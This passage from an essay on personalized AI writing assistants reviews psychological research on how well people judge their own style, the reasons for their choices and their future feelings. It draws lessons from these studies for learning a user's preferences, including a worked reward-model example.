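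Editing increased the drafts' similarity to the participants' own writing more than their similarity to other people's writing, so participants were adding something of their own rather than just making the text sound more human. One changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" down to "an amazing man". But the edited drafts were still much closer to AI text than to the editor's unaided writing, and they also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than that unaided writing.

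The participants did not share this impression. On average, they rated their edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. They rated the original drafts clearly lower, so they could tell that something was wrong with them, but they seem to have felt that their edits had fixed it.

Participants' ratings of the AI-assisted texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's similarity scores (r = 0.244), and the two shared about 6% of their variation. The calculation compares texts by the same person, so the weak correlation isn't due to some people rating more generously than others. A developer who had only these ratings would learn little about which of a person's texts LUAR would score as most similar to that person's writing.

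Giving a model samples of someone's writing does not guarantee a good imitation either. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) showed six models, including GPT-4o, five texts by an ordinary writer and asked them to recreate another text from a summary in that writer's style. They repeated this for 400 writers and tested the results with programs that identify authors. The models partly captured people's style in emails and news articles but did poorly on blogs and forum posts. More samples helped only a little.

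### Feeling like the author

People can put their name to a text without feeling that it is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), participants wrote postcards with and without AI. They felt less ownership of personalized AI texts than of texts they had written themselves, but they usually did not name the AI as an author when publishing the AI texts. A second study gave participants randomly assigned texts but told them the texts were personalized. The effect appeared again, so it did not depend on the texts actually resembling the participants' own writing.

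The experience of writing may also affect whether a text feels authentic. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 professional writers while they worked with personalized and ordinary AI tools. These writers tied authenticity more to the process of writing than to the finished text. So another possible explanation for the high ratings in Baumler's study is that editing a draft for two minutes or more made it feel like the participant's own work. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate drafts that someone else had edited to match the raters' style.

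People can also forget whether an idea or text came from them or from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were less likely to remember correctly where an idea or text had come from if they had used AI. They did worst when they had used AI for only one of the two steps. If the manager edits her assistant's drafts for a few months, some of the emails she remembers as examples of her own style may be the assistant's work.

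### Descriptions that fit everyone

People may also accept an AI text because it would suit almost anyone. The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept vague, general statements as descriptions of one's own personality. In Forer's classic experiment, students rated identical personality sketches as accurate descriptions of themselves.

All but one of the 39 students agreed that "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Still, 38 rated the personality test itself 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements they had accepted. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a whole sketch than when they judge each statement. People could be misled in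 the same way when they give a whole email a single rating.

Later experiments varied how researchers presented the sketches. According to Dickson and Kelly, most studies found that people rated a sketch as more accurate if they believed it was prepared specifically for them. People also accepted flattering sketches more readily than unflattering ones. Whether a person or a computer scored the test made no significant difference.

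The effect also occurs when people believe an algorithm has analyzed them. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021), participants answered dummy questions and all received the same vague report, supposedly based on their answers. On average, they rated its accuracy 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people considered made-up AI predictions about them more valid, personalized and useful when the predictions were positive.

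In one experiment that Dickson and Kelly review, students rated a generic "Barnum" personality sketch as more accurate than their actual personality test results, though less individual. If people judge AI drafts the same way, asking "Does this sound like you?" could favor a bland draft over one that captures the person's habits.

Asking people to choose between descriptions can bring out more self-knowledge, but the results vary. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students tried to tell their own profile from a fake one. They did better than chance with profiles from a standard personality questionnaire, but not with astrological ones. In an earlier test of astrology by Carlson, participants could not pick out their own questionnaire results. In another study that Dickson and Kelly describe, senior and graduate students could tell their real profile from its exact opposite, but a small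 group of sophomores could not. A larger group of sophomores later succeeded, and they recognized their intellectual strengths better than their personality.

The Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept generic descriptions as specific to them, may partly explain why writers in Röttger's study accepted the model's paragraphs. A paragraph generated from a rating of 85 should suit many people who would give that rating. The researchers could have tested how much the individual mattered by also offering writers paragraphs generated for someone else with the same rating. If writers had preferred these just as often, their preference would have reflected little beyond the rating itself.

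### Why people accept the text

People may miss the differences. Most people are poor at recognizing AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right only 50–52% of the time about whether a person or an AI had written a self-description. Expertise in writing does not always help. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers lost confidence in their judgment when they learned that they had preferred AI imitations to human work. People may also look for the wrong signs. The 254 Czech speakers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) at first had mistaken ideas about how rigid and readable AI text is, but they got better at detecting it with immediate feedback.

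But recognizing AI writing is different from recognizing one's own, and some people do notice when a text doesn't sound like them. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, heavy AI users were significantly more likely to say the resulting text was not in their voice. Baumler's participants noticed that the original drafts did not sound like them, and seem to have overlooked only some of what remained after editing. They may have looked for well-known signs of AI, such as the word "delve", and missed the rest.

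Röttger's results better support the idea that writers accept some distortion for the sake of clarity. Writers welcomed gains in clarity and informativeness, which were among the largest changes. They also liked the AI text less when reranking made it less clear and confident. But reranking changed several things at once, so this does not prove that clarity was the reason. Some writers may have liked sounding more extreme, even if they said otherwise when asked in general terms.

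For style, the problem could lie in the measure, LUAR, which may pick up habits that people do not consider part of their style or would rather not keep. In Baumler's study, edits that introduced nonstandard language, including possible typos, made drafts measure closer to the participant's own writing. Someone who leaves an AI's correct spelling alone may know that they make mistakes and prefer the text without them. The study also used LUAR to compare different kinds of text, such as an apology with wedding vows, so it may have underestimated how well the edited drafts captured a person's style.

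Still, the differences that such programs detect can be used to identify people. Wang and colleagues built a statistical profile of each author's style, and 69% to 82% of new texts, depending on the type of writing, were closest to the right profile. Flaws in LUAR also can't explain the results on political opinions, because human readers reported the differences in that study.

Finally, the AI may have expressed people's views better than they did. Writers who had both versions to compare said so in 1,477 cases. Many people struggle to put an opinion into words, and a model can supply a reason they agree with but had not thought of. Reading the draft may also have changed their views.

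Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were. The AI versions made readers' impressions less accurate, which suggests the AI text was not a better guide to what the writers thought. Writers may have been right that the AI text gave their reasons correctly but missed that it exaggerated how strongly they held the view.

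The most likely explanation for the opinion results is that people preferred clearer text and didn't notice, or didn't mind, how strong it sounded. For style, Baumler's results don't show whether people missed the traces of AI or didn't care about them. Either way, the ratings are usable for a developer who wants an assistant that writes well, but less useful for one who wants to predict what a person would write.

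### What friends notice

Friends have read many of a person's messages but did not write the text they are judging. In *Individual Turing Test*, seven friends of one volunteer ranked six possible replies to each message. One was the volunteer's real reply, and the others came from AI systems that used ten years of the volunteer's messages. The friends ranked the real replies first more often than those of any AI system. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked one system's replies above the real ones.

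Training the model further on the messages helped it match the volunteer's style in everyday chat. Letting it look up old messages helped more with questions about opinions and preferences, and combining the two worked best. An imitation can therefore get a person's tone right and their views wrong, or the reverse, and a single rating for likeness would not show which. These results come from one volunteer and a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might fool more friends.

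Friends did less well at the impersonation game that Wellyanto and colleagues devised. Ten groups of three friends played it without any AI, with one friend imitating another. The third friend identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing. Those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average. The assigned topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, gave players little opportunity to reveal anything personal.

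When an AI replaced the human impersonator, some friends noticed that it overdid a real habit. One complained about "the overuse of emojis", and another noticed that a favorite phrase came too early in the conversation. A third, who had called the AI incompetent, became suspicious when it did not push back as the real person would have. The AI had worked partly from the person's own description of his style. Even an accurate list of habits may leave out how often or when a person uses them.

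People can mistake an AI imitation for someone they know well. In *IMPersona* (2025), the best AI imitation passed as the real person 44% of the time, and imitations sometimes fooled even family members. The judges in that study talked to one partner at a time, whereas the volunteer's friends could compare a real reply with the imitations.

We can't conclude from these studies that friends know a person's style better than the person does, because the two groups answered different questions. The friends had to identify which reply was real, which has a right answer. Röttger's writers chose the text they would rather use, and Baumler's participants rated how well a text captured their style. None of these studies had authors and their friends answer the same question about the same edited drafts, which a fair comparison would require.

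## How well people know the reasons for their choices

Personalized systems can learn from people's choices and from what people say about them, including complaints and written principles. An explanation can be more useful than a click because it shows the developer what to change. But the explanation can be wrong even when the click reflects what the person prefers. If the manager dislikes a draft because it sounds cold but blames its length, her assistant will write shorter drafts that are just as cold.

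Psychologists have argued about how well people know their own reasons since *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) proposed that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passersby were shown four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they decide. No one gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have played a part, nearly everyone said no.

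In another study, students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the related answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

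People also credited things that had made no difference. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. For some, the scene included a description of the baby's messy crib, and 86% of them said this passage had increased the emotional impact. Students whose version left the passage out found the scene just as moving.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with other members of their culture, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. People would find it plausible that they liked a stocking for its knit but not for its place on a table. Their answers are often correct because the shared theories are often correct.

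If this is right, outsiders with the same theories should guess people's reasons just as well. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read the file of an applicant for a counseling job. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgments.

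| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and real effects | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders knew it equally well (0.98). On the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-insight only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

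Their standard is useful for personalization. If the manager says she chose a draft because it was clear and polite, she may be right, but a developer could have guessed the same about anyone.

### Objections to the studies

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

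Smith and Miller made more basic objections in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). They argued that Nisbett and Wilson's claim could not be refuted as stated, that it did not define the mental processes people supposedly cannot report, and that it defined causes in a way that kept participants from identifying them. They also objected to the statistical tests in several studies. When they reanalyzed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes. The original analysis compared group averages, which can hide the accuracy of a reader who correctly reports an unusual reaction. Each correlation was also based on only five details, so the low ones are very imprecise.

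A later critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), challenges the use of outsiders as a comparison, because readers and outsiders can reach similar answers in different ways.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) examined when people's reports about their own thinking can be trusted. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. Thinking aloud during a task therefore produces the most reliable reports, though asking a specific question immediately afterwards can also work. After a delay, people have to search long-term memory, which takes effort, so they often infer a plausible answer instead. If they never paid attention to what they are asked about, they can only infer.

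In one example, a boy had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. Experimenters asked him how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, and he said he did not know. When they pressed him, he described the difference incorrectly. Users are in a similar position when they must give a reason for every rating on a feedback form.

Ericsson and Simon argue that Nisbett and Wilson's studies asked participants for information they could not have had in memory. Some questions were hypothetical, and others came too late or were easy to answer without remembering anything. In many of the studies, the "cause" was a difference between two groups, and each participant had been in only one. The stocking study raises a similar problem. Some shoppers who picked the pair on the right would have picked it in any position, and they could not have known from their experience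 whether they were among these people.

With better questions, people's reports can match their behavior almost perfectly. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants sorted cards and stated the rule they were following each time. Their sorting matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting by a rule is an unusually easy case, because people have to keep the rule in mind to do the task. People report a process less fully once repetition has made it automatic. The manager may therefore be least able to explain her choices in the kinds of email she writes most often.

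The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, and what they plan. Ericsson and Simon point out that their model predicts people can report nearly the same things. Researchers still argue about the stockings study, though. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite it against introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

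### Asking how instead of why

*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated Johansson and colleagues' experiment with swapped photographs to test whether careful questioning helps people notice that a choice is not theirs. Thirty students each made 15 choices, and the experimenter swapped the photographs in three of them. After two of the swaps, the experimenter showed the student the wrong photograph and asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, the photograph stayed face down while the student answered questions about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

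The interviewer took each student back to the moment the pictures appeared and asked what they had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided. She never asked why they had chosen the face. When students spoke in general terms, she brought them back to that particular choice. They turned the photograph over only at the end.

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. These totals include swaps that students identified only afterwards, in some cases after hearing about the trick. On the spot, they detected 8 of 25 (32%) with the interview and 5 of 48 (10%) without it.

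The interview clearly helped, but it's hard to tell which part. The ordinary explanations took a minute at most, so interviewed students spent far longer recalling the faces. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this as following the original experiment's procedure, and they checked that the interviewer did not suggest anything about the faces.

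The result is also more about memory than reasons. A student who detects a swap remembers which face they chose, but may still be wrong about why they chose it. Interviewed students gave much richer accounts, averaging 2,900 words compared with 208. One said, "I imagine how she would react if I said hello", but the experiment could not show whether this had determined the student's choice.

A developer can't spend 30 minutes questioning the manager about each draft. The developer could instead ask her what she noticed first in a draft before asking what was wrong with it, but Petitmengin and colleagues did not test anything so short.

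### How much each feature counts

Many stated preferences are about what matters more, such as "I care more about accuracy than tone". Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know what matters more to them when they choose.

They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. In two of them, participants made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen, and the traffic nearby. The third study used real movies, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used certain shortcuts.

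To check these reports, Morris and colleagues estimated from the choices how each participant had actually decided. In the standard model, a person gives each option a value V:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the option's score on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. A computer searches for the weights that best explain the 100 choices. Other versions of the model represent shortcuts, in which a person may decide by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or look only at which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. The standard model was the best fit for only 40% of participants. Earlier studies had assumed it described everyone, so they probably misjudged how well people knew their own weights.

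The weights people reported were close to the estimated ones. The correlation for each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which makes a perfect correlation easy to get, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. People described their method less accurately. Between 35% and 47% correctly said, for every shortcut, whether they had used it, compared with 17% expected by chance.

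These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher.

Morris and colleagues also ran a more demanding version of the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. New participants saw all 100 choices of one earlier participant and tried to infer that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. They averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 of the people who had made the choices. So people knew something about their own weights that an attentive observer could not infer. They may have relied partly on memories of past choices or on beliefs about themselves, but a developer can use the information whatever its source.

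Asking people for their weights should help most at the beginning, when an assistant has seen only a few of their choices. These studies compared stated weights with weights estimated from people's choices, so the results can't show that asking improves on a model that has already seen 100 choices from the same person.

An assistant's users would also have a harder task than the participants, who knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and saw every attribute named in a table. Users reading an email would have to judge attributes such as warmth and directness for themselves. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of how less explicit attributes influence them. They also asked only about past choices, not future ones.

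People's accuracy about the reasons for their choices varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits reliably predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had. A developer therefore can't identify the users who give reliable reasons by asking people how well they know themselves.

These results don't contradict the stocking study. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants could see and had reason to consider, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that hardly anyone would think of. Someone could correctly report how much weight they gave to kitchens and still favor whichever home appeared on the right.

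### What other people know better

People who describe themselves to an assistant may also mention their personality. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) examined which of these descriptions to trust by comparing 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings from four friends and up to four strangers per person. She predicted that people would be better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, such as a tendency to worry, and that others would be better judges of very desirable or undesirable traits.

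WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) reports that people rated their own inner states, such as anxiety and sadness, more accurately than friends or strangers could, but had difficulty rating their own intelligence, attractiveness and creativity. Vanity doesn't fully explain this difficulty. In a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire notes that some people overestimated themselves, others underestimated themselves, and self-ratings overall had almost no relationship to reality. Close friends and relatives often rated people more favorably than people rated themselves, but their ratings still distinguished the more intelligent from the less intelligent.

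Vazire studied personality traits, not writing, but the same difference may apply. The manager says long messages make her anxious, and she is probably the best source for that because it is an inner state. She also says she writes clear, witty emails, but her colleagues may be better judges of that because she would like it to be true.

### "I like short answers"

Knowing what one prefers, knowing how one weighs features and knowing what caused a choice are therefore different. If the manager says she dislikes a draft, she is reporting a reaction, and even Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know their own evaluations better than observers do. If she says that length matters more to her than tone, she is describing her weights, which Morris's participants could often do when the features were plainly visible. If she says she rejected a draft because it was long, she is making a claim about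 a cause, and she could be wrong if something else influenced her without her noticing, such as the order in which she saw the drafts.

Suppose she tells her assistant, "I like short answers". Over the next month, she compares 100 pairs of answers to questions about contracts, each pair with one long and one short answer, and picks the long one 65 times. In many of the pairs, only the long answer includes a worked example:

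| Pairs | Number | Picked long | Picked short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the long answer has an example | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Both answers or neither have an example | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| All pairs | 100 | 65 | 35 |

A model that follows her rule literally will always choose the short answer and agree with 35 of her 100 choices. A reward model trained on those choices with length as its only input will assign the long answer a higher utility, by ln(65/35), or about 0.6, under the Bradley–Terry formula. It will therefore always choose the long answer and agree with 65 of her choices.

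A reward model that also includes a term for examples can reconcile the two. When both answers have an example or neither does, the extra length changes the utility by ln(5/15), or about −1.1, so her rule is correct. When only the long answer has an example, the length and the example together add ln(60/20), or about 1.1, so the example alone adds about 2.2. This model matches 75 of her choices. It also predicts that she would pick a short answer with an example over a long one without an example 96% of the time, since the difference in utility is 3.3. She has never seen such a pair, so this prediction depends on the assumption that the two effects add up.

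In this case, she knew one of her weights but left out a larger one. A developer who trusted only her rule would remove the examples she values, while trusting only the total would make the answers longer than she wants.

If she had also picked the long answer in 15 of the 20 evenly matched pairs, the rule would describe her choices poorly. She might have inferred it from a common theory, such as that busy people like short answers. Her choices might have depended on position, if the assistant always displayed the long answer on the right and she favored that side as the shoppers did. A model would then learn a preference for long answers from an effect of the layout, and she could not correct it because she would not know that the position had influenced her.

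She may also have meant the rule as an instruction rather than a description of herself. If so, her choices are no reason to overrule her.

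## How well people predict what they will do and like

When the manager tells her assistant that she likes short answers, she is also predicting that she will be happier next month if it keeps its answers short. The PRISM participants who wrote down how an AI should behave were also guessing about answers they had not yet seen. Even rating a finished draft can involve a prediction. The manager knows what she thinks of the draft now, but not whether she will be glad tomorrow that she sent it, or whether she will tire of an assistant that always writes this way.

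Psychologists call predictions of one's own future feelings affective forecasts. Wilson and Gilbert's review *Affective Forecasting* separates four parts of such a prediction: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. The first is usually the easiest to predict. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) noted in *Immune Neglect* that most people know they would enjoy a weekend in Paris more than gallbladder surgery, but suspected that people are worse at predicting how long a feeling will last.

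### The impact bias

Gilbert and colleagues compared people's predictions with later reports in three real settings, using a 1-to-7 scale of happiness "in general". Students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and students who had broken up within the past two months reported how happy they were. Assistant professors predicted how they would feel after winning or losing tenure (a permanent post), and former assistant professors reported how they felt after the decision. Voters leaving the polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas predicted how happy they would be, then reported by telephone a month later how happy they were.

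| Event | Forecast happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup, two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Tenure denied, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Preferred candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| New relationship, six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Preferred candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |

In all three settings, people expected a bad outcome to leave them much less happy than it did. Their forecasts for good outcomes were more accurate, and only the one about tenure was significantly wrong. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) use the term "impact bias" for the tendency to overestimate how strong or lasting a feeling will be.

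These early samples have weaknesses. As Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge, students who had never had a breakup might be the ones who would take it hardest. Also, only seven of the professors had lost a tenure decision in the previous five years. The election study avoided the first problem by following the same people, but it reached only 25 of its 57 voters, 15 of whom had backed the loser.

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes. People may picture the wrong event or rely on a mistaken theory of what makes people happy. They may exaggerate to motivate themselves, like a student who decides that failing algebra would mean a life of poverty. They may also imagine their first reaction and adjust too little for the passage of time. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* describes a similar mistake, in which people judge a blind person's happiness by imagining becoming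 blind rather than being blind. Likewise, a user choosing a joking tone for an assistant may imagine their reaction to the first joke but not how they will feel after two hundred.

People also concentrate on the event and forget that deadlines, meals and other people will fill the same week. Wilson and Gilbert call this focalism.

The remaining cause, immune neglect, applies only to bad events. People make themselves feel better after a setback in many ways, such as finding reasons they never wanted the prize, but they don't foresee doing so. Voters who opposed George W. Bush rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected their opinion to stay the same if he won. A month after his victory, before he had taken office, they rated him 3.60. Gilbert and colleagues also staged setbacks in the laboratory, including unflattering feedback about students' personalities from either a computer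 program or a team of skilled clinicians. Across these experiments, people expected to stay unhappy for just as long whether or not the setback would be easy to explain away.

If this carries over to AI assistants, the manager may overestimate how long criticism of her emails would bother her. She might then ask for a gentler assistant when a blunt one would have suited her well enough.

### Choosing next week's snack

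A person's state when choosing can also distort a forecast. Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen had people choose between fruit and junk food for a snack they would receive a week later, some of them in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. Their choices should have depended on how hungry they would be when the snack arrived, but their hunger when choosing also had a significant effect.

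The manager's equivalent of hunger might be impatience. If she rates drafts at six on a Friday, after thirty other messages, she may favor curt ones she would find rude on Monday morning. Rating at different times of day would partly even this out, but if she always rates at the end of the day, her assistant will learn what she likes when she is tired. Impatience is milder than hunger, though, so its effect on her ratings may be smaller.

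### A dispute about the question

In most studies of the impact bias, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general. Afterwards, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people answer the first question by predicting how they will feel about the event. If so, the studies compare predicted feelings about the event with reported happiness in general.

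One study involved 394 students who favored a candidate in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, some students predicted how happy they would feel "in general" if Barack Obama won, and others predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference, and Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50, respectively, on a nine-point scale.

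How accurate the students' forecasts appeared after the election depended heavily on the question's wording. Students who rated their general happiness felt less strongly than the forecasts had suggested, whichever side they were on. Those who rated their happiness about the result had forecast it accurately on average, though Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between forecast and feeling was 0.89 for happiness about the result and 0.30 for general happiness. The 0.89 is high partly because the calculation combines both camps, and it was easy to predict which would be happier.

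In a follow-up, another 200 students answered one version of the question and then said how they had understood it. Of those who saw the "in general" version, 75% or 81% had taken it to be about the election result, depending on how the researchers described the two readings.

Students' forecasts about an exam showed a similar pattern. Those who got a lower grade than they expected had forecast a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9, but reported 6.36. Another group first answered two questions that clarified what they were being asked to forecast, and their average error was 0.63 points instead of 1.94. That group also forecast how happy they would feel about a low grade itself. Their average forecast was 4.34, close to the 4.04 they reported afterwards.

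The students' forecasts of how happy they would be about the grade were right on average, but many individuals were wrong. Across everyone in the group, the forecasts had a correlation of only 0.31 with what people later felt. Levine and colleagues suggest the correlation was low because "lower than expected" covered too much, from a slight disappointment to a failed exam. Accuracy on average is little help to a developer building an assistant for one of these students.

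Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. When researchers asked after a delay, people had overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations if the question was about their general feelings, and by 0.37 if it was about the event. When researchers asked about the event immediately, the average error was close to zero.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies, sorted the questions badly, merged conditions meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) report in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that these corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the near-zero figure to 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism could explain why people misread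 the question, since someone who expects an event to matter greatly will think of little else. Levine and colleagues tested this and found that students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question.

The two sides even disagreed about what counts as asking immediately. To settle this, Levine and colleagues showed 94 people a short version of a news article in which a child dies, and asked how bad the full article would make them feel. They predicted an average of 4.92 out of 9. Other people read the full article, and those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The average was 3.41 among those who first answered questions such as how well written the story was, and 2.93 among those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. People had predicted their immediate reaction fairly well, but that reaction faded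 within minutes.

Researchers still disagree about the size of the bias in predictions of immediate reactions. But even with Wilson and Gilbert's corrections, the overestimate was largest for general feelings after a delay, and both sides accept that people overestimate how long an event will affect them. *Misestimation of Future Feelings* later treated the intensity of a feeling, its frequency and a person's overall mood as separate things to predict.

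The wording and timing of a developer's questions therefore matter. When the manager answers "How do you feel about this draft?" while reading it, she has to predict very little. To answer "Would you be happier with a more critical assistant?", she has to predict her general happiness at some later time, which is where the studies found the largest errors.

### Ranking people and ranking drafts

A forecast can be too high or too low and still be useful. Mathieu and Gosling argued this in 2012 after reanalyzing the raw data of 16 studies with 1,074 participants, who had all forecast a feeling and later reported it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, they concluded that people forecast better in relative terms than in absolute ones. For example, two students might both expect to feel terrible about failing a test, one more so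 than the other. If both feel less bad than they expected, but the one who expected to feel worse still does, their forecasts were too pessimistic but ranked the two students correctly.

This supports personalized feedback less strongly than it first appears to. Levine and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 between people's forecasts and how they felt, so forecasts accounted for only about 8% of the differences in feeling. The analysis also compared different people, whereas a preference label ranks answers for one person. For example, the manager could correctly predict that she will be harder to please than her colleagues but wrongly predict which of two drafts she will be glad she sent.

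More recent evidence has a similar limit. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) asked visitors to a university hospital to name a personal event due in four weeks, such as signing for a new home or having dinner at their mother-in-law's. The 295 participants in the final sample predicted how they would feel about it on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), then rated their actual feelings by telephone within eight hours of the event. On average, they predicted 6.99 and reported 7.49.

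Forecasts and feelings were correlated, but some participants had named a pleasant event and others an unpleasant one, so part of the correlation required little self-knowledge. The error was larger for unpleasant events. Christophe and Hansenne describe this as underestimating the feeling, but higher scores on their scale mean feeling better. Someone who expects a 3 and reports a 5 after breaking bad news to relatives has therefore overestimated their distress, much as Gilbert's voters did. The study used a new design rather than repeating an earlier experiment, and for pleasant events it found the opposite of the impact bias.

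### Predicting one's own conduct

To answer "Would I say this?", the manager has to predict her own behavior, which people may do less well than they think. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) starts from the finding that people typically think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. This could be because they are too cynical about others or too flattering about themselves. The magazine *The Psychologist* reviews research on this question and reports that people predict their peers' behavior more accurately than their own, so the main error seems to be in how they see themselves.

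People may have known their own weights better than observers did in the rental-home experiments because caring about kitchens earns no moral credit. By contrast, people like to see themselves as generous, and the friends and strangers in Vazire's research were also most useful for judging traits of that kind. The manager would probably like to be patient with suppliers, which may be why a warm two-paragraph reply looks to her like something she would write. She might predict a colleague's reply more accurately than her own.

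However, a prediction about peers can be accurate for the group without being accurate for each person in it. Someone may know that half of the office will give to a collection without knowing which half. People who say they will give could be too optimistic on average and still be more likely to give than people who say they won't. A developer could then use their predictions to judge who is more likely to give, but should not assume that everyone who says they will give will do so.

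What people say they would do when faced with a moral choice can be far from what they do when the choice is real. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), a team led by Oriel FeldmanHall had people choose between their own financial gain and another person's welfare. People were significantly more likely to harm the other person for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. In a second study, as the team added detail about the situation to the hypothetical version, people's answers moved gradually closer to what people did in reality.

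Some of the error in people's predictions may therefore come from how little they know about the situation they are imagining. A manager who is asked "Would you send this to a supplier?" has to imagine the supplier. She might answer differently after reading the supplier's message and seeing that this is the third delay since spring.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person. According to a commentary by Bialek (2019), 208 participants first answered hypothetical versions of this dilemma. They then chose, either on paper or apparently for real, whether to let five mice receive an electric shock or to shock a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know that.

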